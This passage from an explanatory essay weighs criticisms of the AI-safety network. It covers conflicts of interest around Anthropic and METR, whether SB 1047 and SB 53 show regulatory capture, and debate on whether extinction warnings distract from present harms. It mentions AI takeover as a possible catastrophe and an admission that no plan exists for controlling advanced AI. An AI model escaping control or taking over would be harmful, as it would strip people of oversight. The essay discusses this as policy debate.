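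The conflict of interest is real, and people inside the movement worry about it too, but Bass exaggerates it. A company does not pay a charity just because the charity's donor owns its shares, and METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Bass is also wrong that the network would collapse if Anthropic did. Good Ventures had $5.9 billion in assets in June 2023, when Anthropic was a small part of anyone's fortune.

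The bills are a better test of the accusation, and they give it little support. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 exempted small developers, the firms that a captured regulator would be expected to burden. Andreessen Horowitz's more careful objection to SB 1047 was that if courts could hold larger companies responsible for what others did with their models, those companies might stop giving away the models that start-ups often build on. That was a reasonable fear about SB 1047, but SB 53 contains no such liability.

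Some sceptics suspect that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Shultz notes that Anthropic's listing documents contained apocalyptic warnings. Companies disclose remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits, so those warnings are little evidence of what anyone there believes. Hubinger's reply is harder to read as advertising, since few firms would tell customers, two months before a stock-market listing, that they have no plan for controlling what they hope to build.

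### A distraction from present harms?

Critics on the other side complain that the network protects companies. Müller and Spielkamp argue that talk of superintelligence treats its arrival as settled, so governments ask how to make it safe instead of whether anyone should build it. In their view, such talk also suits investors, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if it kills everyone. Meanwhile, they argue, companies avoid paying for discrimination, pollution or the manipulation of users.

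Müller and Spielkamp argue that people who rank dangers by expected value may leave out those that are hard to quantify. For example, human rights violations can weaken democracies, which may then fail to cooperate against a real threat to humanity. Müller and Spielkamp think this path to disaster is about as plausible as an AI takeover, but it has too many steps for anyone to quantify the risk. They accept that someone would have to study whether this bias exists.

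The claim that longtermists focus on risks that cost companies nothing is less convincing. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which was almost entirely about catastrophes, and a ban on superintelligence would cost them much more. Müller and Spielkamp's definition of longtermism also fits only the strong version, and many people fear AI for reasons that don't depend on it.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms. In their experiments, headlines about extinction did not make people less worried about those harms, so the two concerns do not seem to compete for readers' attention. They may still compete for a minister's time or a regulator's budget, which a survey cannot measure. When Britain renamed its AI institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Müller and Spielkamp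 fear this outcome, but ministers explained it as a turn towards crime and national security, and longtermists were not the only people who wanted that turn.
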